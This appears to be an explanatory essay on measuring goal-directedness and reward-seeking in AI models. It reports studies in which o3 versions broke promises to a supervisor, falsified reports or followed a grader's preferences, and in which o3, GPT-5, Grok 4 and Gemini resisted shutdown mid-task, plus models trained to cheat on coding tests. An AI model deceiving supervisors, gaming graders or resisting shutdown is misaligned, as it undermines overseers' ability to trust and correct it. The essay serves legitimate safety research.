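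The opposing party serves the same purpose as the free food. If a model learned only that the grader likes comprehensions, it might conclude that users like them too and write them to please users. Preliminary experiments with a single party had this problem. The researchers also couldn't state the preferences in the prompt, because capable models may take such a statement for a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

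For each saved version of o3, the team trained 36 copies, covering six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and both directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor over each other party grew between the early and late versions. The gaps between the other three parties changed much less. This counts against the possibility that later versions were just better at absorbing documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The grader's gain was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

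### A broken promise

In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its work.

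| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In the late version, most of the change came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty, since the other copy broke its promise about as often as the model had before reading any documents. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

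A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain these results. A model with only that habit would have broken its promise at a similar rate whatever it had read about the grader, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing for spoiled food. More training made o3 more sensitive to the supposed reward but made the rats less sensitive to theirs. The variety of the training may explain the difference, since the rats pressed the same lever for the same food while a model like o3 trains on many kinds of task. That would fit the prediction that varied training favors general strategies, but one training run can't confirm it.

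It's less clear that the late version planned. A model can follow a rule such as "write in whatever style the grader likes" by using its belief about the grader, without forecasting what each style would earn. Some written reasoning suggests more than rule-following. In one example, a model considered whether the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise, and decided to break the promise. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, describes a simpler case. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

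Whatever the mechanism, this isn't yet a drive toward self-preservation. A model might seek a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between the two.

To check the method on models with known preferences, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead. Redwood Research supplied another gpt-oss-120b model, whose training had taught it to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only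 from 2 points to 15.

Negative results are harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents in complex tasks. A gap near zero may therefore mean that the model's behavior does not depend on its grader, or only that the model did not recall the documents. The same uncertainty applies to the failure to find the effect in Olmo 3.

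### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI, tested shutdown more directly. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Schlatter's team counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer further problems.

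Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Adding that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work still left Grok 4's rate at 67 percent. An instruction to put shutdown above everything else lowered it to 2 percent.

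Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted any action other than continuing straight into the shutdown as a failure to comply. This standard is stricter than Palisade's, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
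|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with directions for complying | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No instruction about priority, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Even with no failures in that many runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, so these results can't rule out rare resistance. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, in 500 runs each.

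The last row is nearly a devaluation test, because staying switched on is useful to a model only while it has math problems left to answer. A model with a general habit of avoiding shutdown should have resisted whether or not any problems were left. All three models stopped resisting when there was nothing left to do, so the results don't fit a broad trained-in drive for survival.

They fit a narrow kind of derived drive much better. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. It had a goal from the user, predicted that shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal, and acted on the prediction. Training may also have reinforced a habit of finishing whatever task is in progress. That habit would have nothing to respond to after the last problem, so the control experiment can't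 distinguish it from a fresh calculation. It seems most likely that training made the model persistent and that the model worked out from the shutdown message what threatened the task.

Some of the resistance may instead have come from Gemini treating the message as part of the puzzle. Its output raised this possibility in 33 percent of the noncompliant runs without the advance warning and 89 percent of those with it. A model that treats the message as an obstacle it is supposed to get past is following its instructions as it interprets them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore consider the behavior a real risk of accidents, but not good evidence that the models have aims of their own.

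One reader objected that this explanation concedes too much, because it implies that the models recognized that staying on would help, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. A developer can write an instruction about shutdown but can't list every other harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that the narrow kind had always been the worry, since a model that reasons this way about many tasks will often reach the same conclusion.

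The reader is right that Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments require only a goal and a prediction, not a separate wish to survive, and that the original experiment contains both. But the researchers are also right about what the experiment leaves unproved. A drive that disappears when the user states a priority is much less dangerous than one that persists, and of the results here, only Grok 4's 67 percent looks like a drive that persists.

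Thorstad draws a similar limit in his 2026 critique. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that later ones probably will too unless developers intervene, but he denies that this supports the claim that models will resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. Palisade's experiment used a single kind of task in which resistance did no harm, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions. He adds that a model's other goals may outweigh its reasons to stay on, as in his example of the bank he wouldn't rob. The DeepMind results can be read as a case of this. But he is too generous in treating the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most runs until someone told them not to.

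### When being switched off would help

A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, suggests a sharper test. It concerns an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent somebody else from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and reasoning, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One assumption is that the agent predicts its own later choices and uses these predictions to decide now. The theorem therefore covers planners, but gives no reason to expect the same behavior from a reactive policy.

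Suppose the mail robot has ten letters to deliver and a damaged wheel that slows it down. It could deliver only three of them, but pressing its off switch would bring out a spare robot that would deliver all ten. A planner whose goal is to get the letters delivered, and whose plans account for the spare, should let a person press the switch or press it itself. A robot trained to avoid switches would roll away and deliver three. Making shutdown useful would distinguish the two kinds of drive better than giving a clearer instruction does, because the response to an instruction also depends on what the model has learned about obedience.

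Researchers could likewise run the shutdown experiment on two copies of a model trained on contrastive documents. One copy would learn that graders reward it for finishing tasks despite a shutdown notice, and the other that they reward immediate compliance. A large difference in how much the copies resisted shutdown would connect that resistance to the pursuit of reward. If both copies recalled what they had learned and still resisted equally, something else would have to explain the behavior.

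### Scoring how much a behavior looks like an agent's

The tests so far depend on someone choosing a revealing change. Other researchers have tried to compute a score for any behavior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system's moves. A *device* description says how the system responds to each input. An *agent* description says what the system is trying to achieve and assumes that it usually takes the best action. With equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

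P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device))

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device description covers every rule that picks a move based on the kind of square ahead and the previous move. Under the agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

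| Behavior of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, narrowly |

The scores are logarithms, so the difference of 6.85 for the direct route means the agent description is about 940 times as probable as the device description. The wall-following triangle resembles the mail robot with two rules. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the triangle's path better than any of the four goals, though an onlooker might think the triangle wants to avoid walls.

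However, this method can't tell a reactive policy from a planner. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is entirely reactive when it runs without search. Yet "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. The score measures which description is more useful to an observer, and Brooks allowed people to speak of his robots' goals in that same sense.

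MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two labels with a degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from assuming it pursues a certain goal. For a single choice, the assumed policy selects action d in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp(β · E[U | d, s])

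where E[U | d, s] is the expected value of the action. The number β sets how competent the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it nearly always takes the best action. MEG uses whichever β predicts the observed choices best, then subtracts the score of a random guess.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average. A coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. It gets the same score whether it plans a route or turns toward the smell.

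MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated policies in a small grid with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward the cliff. As the policies took more random actions, their scores for pursuing the goal fell toward zero. Enlarging the goal lowered even the best policy's score, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is trying to reach it.

One of their theorems applies when the mail robot's morning choices affect its afternoon deliveries only through its battery charge at noon. It guarantees that the robot scores at least as high for pursuing charge as for pursuing deliveries. The measure therefore can't show whether the robot wants a full battery for its own sake or instrumentally, to deliver the mail. To find out, an experimenter would have to break the connection between charge and deliveries, for example by canceling the afternoon's mail.

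The result also depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Any policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own sequence of actions, for the same reason that Shah could invent a utility function for a twitching robot. MEG would therefore reveal little about a language model if researchers measured only the text it writes. Because MEG reflects behavior only in situations that occur, two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves lead them into different situations.

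### Newer measures

Several later measures address these problems. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability. It estimates what a model can do from its performance on subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities on a larger task. A model that can take careful measurements but stops after one measurement gets a low score. This could help reveal a model that holds back, but a model that persists out of habit would score as well as one that follows a plan.

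Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent is closer to the rat experiment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) reports it as a system that would adapt its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. A planner meets this condition at once, but an overtrained rat does not. The mail robot with stored values meets it only while it is still learning, so whether the robot counts as an agent depends on whether "the system" includes the learning program.

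*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. On each trial, the agent must choose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, a veto or a postponement. The researchers change the fact that should determine the choice and check whether the action changes in the right direction. They also add irrelevant cues and check whether the action stays the same, because an agent that responds to every change would otherwise look sensitive to consequences. They score only the action, not the agent's explanation. But a fixed rule can also respond to the right fact, so passing the test doesn't show that the agent forecasts consequences.

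In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behavior of a language-model agent that had to reach a goal on a grid, and also probed its activations. The activations contained a rough map of the agent's position and the goal's, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. As the agent reasoned, the activations shifted from spatial cues toward the next action. This is better evidence than behavior alone, but it doesn't show that the map caused the moves.

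*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, found something like overtraining within a single simulation. Agents worked on an instrumental goal for a period before they were supposed to return to their original one. The longer this period lasted, the further their actions and stated goals departed from the original. An agent may therefore keep pursuing a means it derived from a goal after that means has stopped serving the goal. Tests at the beginning and end could classify the same agent differently.

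*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from internal states, and criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition in particular. The conclusion is plausible for a single score meant to cover every system, since someone has to choose the variables and the possible goals. It is a much weaker objection to a specific experiment, because whether a late version of o3 breaks its promise more often after reading one set of documents than another doesn't depend on the observer's idea of a goal.

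### Few situations are truly new

All the behavioral tests depend on presenting a change that training has not already covered. Adams and Dickinson controlled what their rats experienced in the experiment, so they could be confident that no rat had worked for the food after coming to dislike it. Nobody has such control over a language model. Its training text includes stories about machines that resist being switched off, and may include discussions of the shutdown experiments. Reinforcement learning may have added thousands of tasks in which tools fail, instructions conflict or rules change halfway through. A model that responds sensibly to a changed consequence may have predicted the result, or it may have learned what to do in similar situations.

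Invented facts only partly rule out a stored response. Before Højmark's experiment, no model had learned that its grader preferred single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership insisted on double ones. But a model could already have learned to follow graders in general, and the new fact would then trigger that habit. Stored habits are less able to cover changes that require several unfamiliar steps, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Even then, the test can only make a stored response a less likely explanation.

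The table applies the tests to three kinds of policy. The first, labeled "Reactive", reacts without forecasting and has no self-protective behavior. The second also reacts without forecasting, but training has given it a drive, such as avoiding its off switch.

| Test | Reactive | Trained-in drive | Planner | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the outcome worthless, then test without feedback | Acts as before | Continues the protective behavior although it has become useless | Stops at the first opportunity | Stored links between actions and outcomes can produce the same drop; a planner may not have noticed the change |
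| Move the off switch | Ignores it in both places | Avoids the old place, or anything that looks like a switch | Avoids the new place once it knows about it, if staying on serves its goal | A broad habit may already cover the new place |
| Teach two copies opposite beliefs about the grader | Little difference, unless a rule uses the belief | The same | A large difference if it values reward, otherwise little | The model may not recall the documents or may suspect a test; following the grader needs no forecast |
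| Request shutdown before and after the task is finished | Complies both times | Resists both times if the habit concerns shutdown, or only before if it concerns unfinished work | Resists only before, if nothing it values more forbids it | Unclear instructions; the model may think that resisting is part of the puzzle |
| Make shutdown help the goal | No change | Still resists | Allows shutdown or seeks it | Trained obedience also produces compliance |
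| Compare agent and device descriptions | Either may fit better | Either may fit better | The agent description usually fits better | The score depends on the descriptions allowed, not on how the system chooses |
| Measure MEG | Low or high, depending on what it does | Can be high for the means, such as battery charge | High for the goal, and sometimes for the means | The choice of variables and situations can change the score |
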